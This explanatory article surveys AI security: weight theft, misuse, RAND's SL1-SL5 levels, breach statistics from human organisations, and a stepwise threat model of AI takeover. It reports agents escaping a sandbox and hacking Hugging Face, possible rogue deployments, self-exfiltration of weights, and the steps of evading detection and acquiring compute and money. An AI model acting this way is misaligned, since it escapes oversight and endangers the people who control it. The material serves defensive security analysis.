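# Whether Security Measures Would Prevent an AI Takeover, and How AI Security Compares with Human Security Practice

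## What security around an AI system is meant to stop

AI security means controlling who can copy an AI system, who can use it and for what, and what the system itself can access. Most of its methods come from older work on protecting computers, banks, laboratories and state secrets. A newer difficulty is that the system can write code and operate a computer, so defenders must guard against it as well as against thieves.

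Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable system could take part in a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's decisive resources and institutions against the will of humans. If a takeover had to begin with a theft, a misuse or an escape, good enough security might stop it at the start. It is unclear how reliably security could do this, since banks, cloud providers and governments have far more practice at it than AI companies and still suffer breaches. It is also unclear whether a takeover would have to get past these defences at all.

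### Where a model is kept and where it runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, and these strengths are called the model weights. A training program sets them by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The chips are in data centres owned by the developer or by a company that rents out computing power. Smaller rounds of post-training then adapt the model to its uses and shape which requests it refuses.

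Training a model produces a file containing its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes, and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, cost under half a cent for about 750 words. The file is worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one. A thief can skip the training data and the giant cluster, and needs only the hardware for inference and knowledge of the network's layout, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

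Inference also happens in data centres. Customers send questions to a server that holds a copy of the weights, and they get back answers but not the weights. This lets the developer block harmful requests with filters, and staff can review logs and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. The stolen model still has the refusals it learned in post-training, but someone who has the weights can remove those refusals more easily than someone who can only send the model questions.

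An agent is a model with tools that works through a task over many steps. Software around the model passes its output to a web browser, a command line or an email account, feeds the result back, and repeats. The model runs on data-centre chips, while the tools operate wherever somebody has connected them, which may be a customer's laptop, a company's network or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where code or an agent runs with limited access to anything else).

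When a company uses its own models internally, the tools may sit very close to the weights. Companies often use models this way before release and with fewer safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, expects the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them. The evaluation group METR argued that tests before public release therefore come too late for several of the worst dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that withdrawing a product or stopping internal use of a model ends the risk from that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

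### Thieves, users and the model itself

The most familiar of security's three jobs is to prevent theft of the model's weights. The attackers may be employees or outsiders, who range from petty criminals to intelligence services. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness mentions the arrest of a Google employee who had taken AI code from the company.

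Code matters because a thief can also profit from knowing how to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This knowledge is in documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a company can't lock it in a single server room as it might the weights. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent this technique, called distillation. US agencies say six China-based firms used it on a large scale to copy from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

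Misuse is a person using a model to cause serious harm, and that person is usually a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Since customers are meant to have access, a developer has to judge requests one at a time, which is difficult because the skill that finds a software flaw for a defender also finds it for an attacker. Staff are a smaller group but face fewer filters, and METR warned that they might use a powerful internal model for their own ideological or practical ends before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

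The remaining job is to keep a misaligned system inside its limits. A system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend, whether or not it is conscious or malicious. In this case the attacker is the model, which has legitimate access, as a dishonest employee would. Security staff call harm from this kind of attacker an insider threat. An escape occurs when an AI system acts outside the computing environment meant to confine it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of their sandbox during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets.

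These jobs overlap a good deal. An agent with enough access could copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both an escape and an exfiltration (the copying of weights or other secrets out of the systems meant to hold them). Someone who steals the weights no longer has to get past the filters against misuse. A person can also tell an agent to escape. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasizes this last possibility, arguing that one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to cause a loss of control. The argument depends heavily on the agent being capable. The paper's own example, an agent called ChaosGPT, was told to cause harm and achieved nothing.

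Defenders apply old ideas such as least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that can read only one project has less access to abuse, but it can also do less work, which is a disadvantage for companies in a race.

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough for a breach. Three layers that each stop nine attacks in ten let through one attack in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail against the same attacks.

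A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker exploits before the people who could fix it know it exists. The agents in the July 2026 incident used one. Situational Awareness says that states find dozens a year, and that these take seven years on average to become public.

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all others. Aschenbrenner wants air-gapped data centres for both training and inference. But RAND points out that commercial models usually have to be online for customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

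### From a breach to a takeover

Writers use "takeover" loosely, but Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This definition excludes cases where a human group uses AI to seize power for itself, or where the world slowly grows too complex for people to steer. Bales defines power roughly as anything, such as money, computing technology or political office, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal.

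He then describes three ways of losing it. Under domination, AI systems illegitimately control what people do. Under incapacitation, people lose the means to make a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is what most writers on takeover have in mind. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power without limit, and he finds the case for the most radical outcomes speculative. The three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about the existential threat. Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

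If a takeover did start with a breach, it could follow the sequence described in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control. In that sequence, an agent escapes its developer's control by copying itself, through theft or by scheming, and then accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. This is a threat model, which describes what to guard against rather than predicting what will happen. Breaking it into steps shows where a defence could interrupt the sequence and who would have to provide that defence.

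| Step | What could interrupt it | Who runs that defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to weights, tools or networks beyond what anyone has allowed | Protection of the weights, least privilege, sandboxes, air gaps | The AI company |
| Staying undetected | Logs, monitoring of agents, intrusion detection | The AI company and any organisation the agent enters |
| Acquiring computing power and money | Identity checks, fraud controls, shutting down suspect servers | Cloud providers, banks, payment firms |
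| Gaining physical or political power | Security of infrastructure and machines, refusal by officials and the public | Governments, utilities, armies, citizens |

How hard it is for a system to gain access depends on where it starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a system's surroundings that matter: how critical the things it interacts with are, what channels it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages cloud servers has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks. When a company gives an agent broad access, the agent already has some of the access it would otherwise have to gain as a first step.

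The longer an AI system goes undetected, the more time it has to take further steps. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

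Computing power limits what a copied AI can do, because terabytes of weights do nothing until they run on suitable chips, which somebody has to pay for. In tests from before December 2025, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud servers, but models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may no longer hold. A government or criminal gang that stole a copy might also supply the hardware. For a system acting alone, *Superintelligence Strategy* cites North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as a model of how it could fund itself.

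The last step is the least understood. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) studies how a civilian government could lose control over critical AI computing, and treats such control as at most an enabling condition for anything larger. A change of regime would require changing the rules about who may exercise power, not just replacing one leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sketches a more direct route, through robots that a capable AI could hack, but the robots it depends on did not yet exist when the paper came out.

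A takeover could also skip the early steps. In Bales's scenario, people have already placed AI systems throughout the economy and the military by the time those systems try to gain more power, and access controls don't stop a system from using the powers its owners gave it. How much security could achieve also depends on how easy the rest of the takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that classic accounts of the danger assume AIs strong enough to take over very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, whether an AI would choose to try is much less clear-cut, and a defence that only lowers its odds of success might be enough to dissuade it.

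## How attackers and defences are graded

A company can't judge its defences until it knows whom they have to stop, because measures that stop a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the levels SL1 to SL5, therefore grades attackers first and then matches defences to them. It draws on published cases of real attacks and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies and six in government national security.

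### Five classes of attacker

The report sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
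| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

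Each class can do whatever the classes below it can. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Nevo and colleagues put attackers as different as a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

### Which attacks are feasible for whom

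An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The report lists 38 of them in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI software, access to isolated networks and stray signals, physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, coercing or planting people. Most of the 38 have appeared in real attacks. An organisation vulnerable to just one of them can usually be compromised, so extra guards don't make up for badly configured software.

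Each vector then gets a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Of the 38 vectors, 20 score 5 for OC5, and none scores above 3 for OC1.

These numbers describe one attempt by one attacker against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, unless the vector targets a specific defence, in which case the company has that defence too. "Success" means getting closer to the weights, so the attacker may still need several more steps to steal them. An attack that works 30 percent of the time (a score of 2) has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

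RAND generally places a measure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 on the attack the measure counters. The last column below applies this rule to human intelligence attacks, as an example.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
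| Access that the organisation itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

Bribery is unlikely to work for an amateur or a lone professional, but it has a 60 to 80 percent chance of working for a crime syndicate. SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop bribery. A company at that level runs an insider threat programme, which combines computer logs with other information about staff to spot malicious behaviour. It also cuts the number of people who can access the weights and requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, so a bribed employee would need an accomplice.

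Getting a spy hired takes a state-level attacker, and the measures against it start at SL4, with a more advanced insider programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. A company at SL3 might therefore cope with a bribed employee but still hire a spy. In all, nine of the 38 vectors are infeasible for attackers below OC4 (eight according to the report's text), and a security team used to dealing with criminals could overlook them.

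### From SL3 to SL5

A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, mainly by shrinking the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines in a few central places, and staff work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Automated systems look for unusual activity, people check sensitive interactions by hand, and an elite outside team with access to the designs and code tries to break in. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

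At SL4 the company builds its most critical barriers into hardware rather than trusting software. At SL5 it also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. It supervises everyone who enters, buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own, and matches the protection the US government gives its most sensitive secrets. If a system breaks down, the company accepts the outage rather than connect an outside device to fix it. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

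In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought companies could do most of their urgent list within about a year. It included centralising copies of the weights, reducing access, hardening the software interfaces, starting insider programmes and hiring serious outside testers. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, was also on the list but harder. They expected other measures to take perhaps five years:

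- hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave
- devices that answer queries without exposing the weights
- isolated networks for training and research

SL5 was not yet achievable, they concluded, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Model weights are far larger than text answers, so the limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights much more than it slows normal use. For example, at a cap of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave, and someone might notice in that time. But RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and crippling to that work.

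Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revised part of the verdict on SL5. It concludes that companies could build an SL5 facility for running finished models today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be poorly suited to a chatbot with millions of users or a training run in which researchers keep changing the code.

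The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working on the wider problem. It had about 40 people that May (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). By March 2026 it had a draft standard and a technical group of 100, including engineers from leading AI companies. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

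*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for training, research and internal use. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller zones for the machines that handle weights directly. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program there interactively. A physical cap on outgoing data should prevent theft even if other defences fail, and anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times.

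An air gap would cut off paying customers, but the draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. If that is right, much of the commercial objection to isolation goes away, but only for models the company is willing to keep to itself.

The drafters don't yet know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, or whether training spread over several sites could work under the limits on transfers. Current AI chips also aren't secure enough, partly because their makers' security designs don't cover physical attacks.

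### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

In July 2026 RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier report. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, and former employees taking information with them. The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five attacker classes.

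A file of weights is easier to defend because it is huge and can stay on servers. At SL2 a company already bans weights from laptops, which removes a whole family of attacks. An insight is spread across many places and people, and it may take only a few sentences to explain, so the data cap that would delay the theft of a terabyte for days would not stop it from leaking. An insight's value also doesn't indicate how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism behind today's language models, one of the most important ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

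Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every later model, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 has formal compartments with their own access lists, and ISL4 separates them cryptographically. At ISL5 nobody may work across the top compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different areas, so compartmentalisation this strict would damage the work it protects. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against top attackers and had serious drawbacks,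 but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified those drawbacks.

An AI coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase might also leak one team's secrets to another, even without an attacker. At ISL4, the company bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. A company may choose different levels for different assets. For example, if it thinks its weights are a more likely target than its methods, it may choose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the methods.

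### How far to trust the levels

Nobody certifies that a company has reached SL3. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims a level is reporting its own interpretation of the benchmarks. They supply at most a draft of the requirements, which are one of four things a compliance regime needs according to another RAND report, which examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules. The other three are capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

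Official standards are being developed. For a July workshop, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a "RAND SL3 Standard" and a government framework for AI data centres. It has also published a first draft of its own security analysis for such centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing.

The scores are also expert judgement. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published numbers are what Nevo and colleagues call a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, spies and physical intrusion, where the evidence is mostly secret. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The disagreement is widest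 at the levels that matter most if governments come to see AI models as strategic assets. RAND suspects that its scores are, if anything, too low, because most advanced attacks never become public.

The scores also measure attacks on a company with basic defences. They help to decide which measures belong at which level, but they don't show how likely an attack is to succeed once a company has adopted those measures. "Likely thwart" has no number attached, so anyone who wants to know how much safer SL4 is than SL3 must rely on the experts' general impression.

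### Where an AI insider would fit

The attacker classes are defined partly by people, months and dollars, which are hard to apply to an AI system working inside the company that built it. Its access resembles that of an attacker in OC3, the class that includes insiders. But RAND assumes that a human insider has much less expertise and fewer resources than a crime syndicate, whereas a capable model might have expert hacking skills and run as thousands of copies. That would bring it closer to OC4 or OC5 in labour, though it would still lack a state's legal cover, field agents and access built up over decades. Because each class includes the abilities of those below it, no single class describes an attacker with this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

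The feasibility scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and risks. Experts can estimate this for criminals and spies from long experience, but there is no comparable record for AI systems. The 2024 report covers only theft of the weights, so it excludes sabotage of research by a model that copies nothing and misuse by a customer with an ordinary account.

Thiergart and colleagues include the AI insider in their threat model as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger. This is plausible for some measures, since a cap on outgoing data or a ban on unsigned code works the same way against a human or an AI. Background checks and confidentiality agreements don't carry over. The first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI, though later versions probably will. In its design, models write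 and run research experiments on confined machines inside the air-gapped network, so a misaligned model would already be inside the air gap that keeps foreign hackers out.

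## Why human organisations are still breached

RAND's levels describe what defences ought to stop. Two yearly studies of breaches show how defences perform in everyday use, at organisations that have run them for decades. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from the year to October 2025. Its data come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google.

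Both studies leave out organisations that nobody attacked and most attacks that failed, so they can't show how likely a well-defended company is to be breached. They do show what went wrong at the victims, and the attackers' most common way in was the same in both. The table's Mandiant figure for stolen credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) comes from SecurityWeek.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
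|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access left over from an earlier break-in | No figure | 10% |

### Flaws, passwords and phone calls

Software flaws were the first step in 31% of breaches in Verizon's latest report, up from 20% in the previous one. Many of the flaws are old. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and 80% of those exploited almost every day had entered the public register of flaws before 2024. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

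The number of flaws and the difficulty of patching them explain slow patching better than laziness does. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix, up from 11, and one of Verizon's partners recorded 527 million instances of such flaws in 2025, against 69 million in 2022. In every year of that data, 60 to 70 percent of instances were still open a week after detection, however good the organisation's process was. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit of how fast anyone can patch. A patch can break a working system, so the organisation has to test it and may have to take the system offline.

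Faster patching doesn't help against a zero-day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, so on average attackers began using a flaw a week before a patch existed. A few flaws exploited months early could lower that average considerably, so it doesn't show that patching is usually too late.

Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset, three times as many as began that way. An attacker who logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. At the median organisation, under 1% of accounts break the rules on password complexity. But 4% of accounts have a password that has already leaked, and complexity does not help once that happens. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, would stop many of these logins, but in one dataset 37% of organisations had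 a cloud administrator account without it.

Verizon finds that people unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches, for example by clicking a bad link or making a careless mistake. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% of Mandiant's cases in a year, which Kutscher credits to better automatic filters. Attackers responded by phoning people instead. A caller with a made-up story can answer questions and adapt, and no filter screens the call. In Verizon's simulated attacks, the median success rate for lures by voice or text was 40% higher than for email. Help desks are an obvious target, and their staff are hard to train against such calls because their job is to help people who can't log in.

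### Suppliers and settings

Other companies were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30% a year earlier. This category includes any breach through a flaw in a vendor's product, so it overlaps heavily with the software flaws above. It also includes thefts from a vendor that stores the customer's data, and intrusions that spread from the vendor's network to the customer's.

A customer can't do much about a careless supplier. Only 23% of the suppliers in one dataset had fully fixed missing or faulty multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

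The SolarWinds breach is the best-known attack through a supplier. SolarWinds sold network-management software called Orion. Russia's foreign intelligence service was inside the company's systems by September 2019, and in 2020 it hid a back door in several Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and sent out as genuine. About 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders exploited that access at only nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House. Installing updates promptly, as security guides advise, exposed customers to the back door. It stayed hidden for months, until the security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

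Bad settings can cause a breach directly, as when an employee puts a database on the internet without access controls. Mistakes like this, including sending data to the wrong person, account for nearly 9% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

Settings also determine how far an intruder can get. Verizon examined the documented techniques for turning an ordinary account into a powerful one and found that tighter permissions would help against about 65% of them, but patches against only about 10%. Maps of permissions inside real organisations suggest that at 16% of these organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account would have at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system.

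Least privilege is the standard remedy, but it is tedious to apply. Cloud services divide permissions so finely that Verizon calls informed decisions about them almost impossible "under normal business time constraints". Administrators therefore tend to grant too much access, and users don't complain about the excess.

### Insiders

People inside the organisation were responsible for 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data, mostly through mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4%, and the most common motive was convenience, as when someone emails company files home to keep working. Espionage was the motive in 4% of the misuse cases. These counts probably miss many cases, because insiders use access their employer granted and leave no sign of a break-in. Verizon reports that simply reviewing a person's recent activity when they resign from a role with sensitive access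 has caught numerous breaches.

Edward Snowden's case shows how much damage a single insider can do. He was a contractor with system administrator access at a US National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. In 2013 he copied classified files and gave some of them to journalists. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, though the NSA had trouble establishing what he had taken.

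Snowden had a security clearance and worked inside the NSA's perimeter, so defences against outsiders were irrelevant. The weakness was that one administrator could copy so much without a second person's approval. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, afterwards announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%. RAND's scheme includes two-person authorisation as early as SL3, the level meant for criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, but the NSA had left it out even though it defends against foreign states.

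Hiring is another weak point. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at companies in many industries, and some employers found that the impostors were among their best recruits. RAND rates planting a job candidate as an attack that takes a state's capabilities, and North Korea is doing it on a large scale. According to Verizon, most of the known cases were aimed at earning wages rather than stealing secrets. In Mandiant's data, the median case went unnoticed for 122 days.

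### Slow detection

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before being detected. In Mandiant's data, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Cases involving the stealthy BRICKSTORM back door averaged 393 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in has gone by the time they investigate such a case.

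Victims found the intrusion themselves only 52% of the time. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, typically to demand a ransom. Some criminals also move too fast for a human to respond. Gangs that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second gang, and the median time they take to do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

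The Salt Typhoon intrusions combined several of these failures. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese government, broke into at least nine large US telecom and broadband companies, including Verizon, and went unnoticed for months. The FBI later said that the campaign had targeted more than 200 US companies across 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported from a White House briefing that the hackers could locate millions of people at will and stole the communications of probably fewer than 100.

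The hackers don't appear to have needed rare skills. In a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, agencies of 13 countries report that the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies had seen no zero-days, though they often don't know how the hackers first got in. At one telecom company, a single administrator account could reach more than 100,000 routers. Such routers are difficult to monitor (CISA, 2025). Many companies kept poor logs, and the hackers erased some of them.

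The government had received a warning in June 2022, when a study commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). CISA kept the study from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attacks. Congress might not have prevented them, however. One of the weaknesses in the study, an old signalling system, helped the hackers with early reconnaissance, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers didn't get in through it.

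T-Mobile came out of the same campaign much better than its rivals. Its security team spent months looking for suspicious activity and found the intruders early. The security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Early detection seems to have made the difference, although one company's success doesn't prove much.

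### Stuxnet and the air gap

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It reached them on equipment that people carried in. It then disrupted the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it.

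The plant had cut its network connection, but it still depended on contractors, software and portable devices from outside. Any isolated site that does useful work has to let in some people, software or devices, and the air gap protects it only as well as the site checks them.

Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but people often go too far and cite it as proof that air gaps fail. The operation required four zero-days, detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery and years of preparation. In RAND's terms it was an OC5 operation, the rarest kind. The damage delayed Iran's enrichment programme without ending it. Sabotage across an air gap is also easier than theft, because the software only has to get in, while a thief who wanted model weights would also have to get terabytes of data out.

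### Attempts, layers and the chance of getting caught

Even decent defences fail if attackers can make enough attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 63% chance after 100. An organisation that stops 99% of phishing messages can therefore expect some to get through if it receives thousands.

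The overall chance of a breach depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If an attacker tries the same trick 100 times on identical systems, and there is a 1% chance that those systems all have the necessary flaw, the attempts succeed or fail together and the overall chance stays at 1%. Real campaigns fall somewhere between 1% and the 63% for independent attempts, and an attacker who varies the method moves closer to 63%.

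Layers of defence protect an organisation much less when they share a weakness. Three independent layers that each fail 5% of the time all fail together in about 1 in 8,000 attacks (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If a shared weakness, such as an administrator account that controls every layer, defeats all three in 1% of attacks, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 100, roughly 80 times higher. A fourth layer would cut the chance to 1 in 160,000 if the layers were independent, but would barely change it if they shared the weakness, so the money would be better spent on finding that weakness.

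Attackers deliberately look for shared weaknesses. Mandiant found ransomware gangs targeting backups, login systems, and the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. A gang that controls this software can lock all of those servers at once, however well each one is protected.

Detection can lower an attacker's overall chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each failed attempt leads to capture with probability d, and capture ends the campaign. On each attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability p, is caught with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before capture is then p / (p + (1 − p)d).

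| Chance that a failed attempt leads to capture | Eventual success if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 34% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

When p, the chance that an attempt works, and d, the chance that a failed attempt is caught, are both small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. Catching ten times as many failed attempts therefore helps about as much as making each attempt ten times less likely to work. Without any detection, an attacker who keeps trying always gets in eventually.

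The formula suits insiders and burglars better than hackers abroad. An employee caught stealing files loses their job and may go to prison. A hacker in a country that won't extradite loses only an email address and can try again the next day, so d is close to zero even if the company blocks and records every attempt. The formula also leaves out the possibility that attackers learn from each failure, which would raise p over time.

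### Who pays for a breach

Many of these weaknesses have known remedies that organisations don't apply, partly because the owner of a system pays for its security now, while much of the loss from a breach comes later and falls on other people.

Suppose a measure costs a company $2 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%. A breach would cost the company $20 million and its customers $80 million. The measure saves the company an expected $1 million a year, so a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it. If customers' losses are included, the expected saving is $5 million a year.

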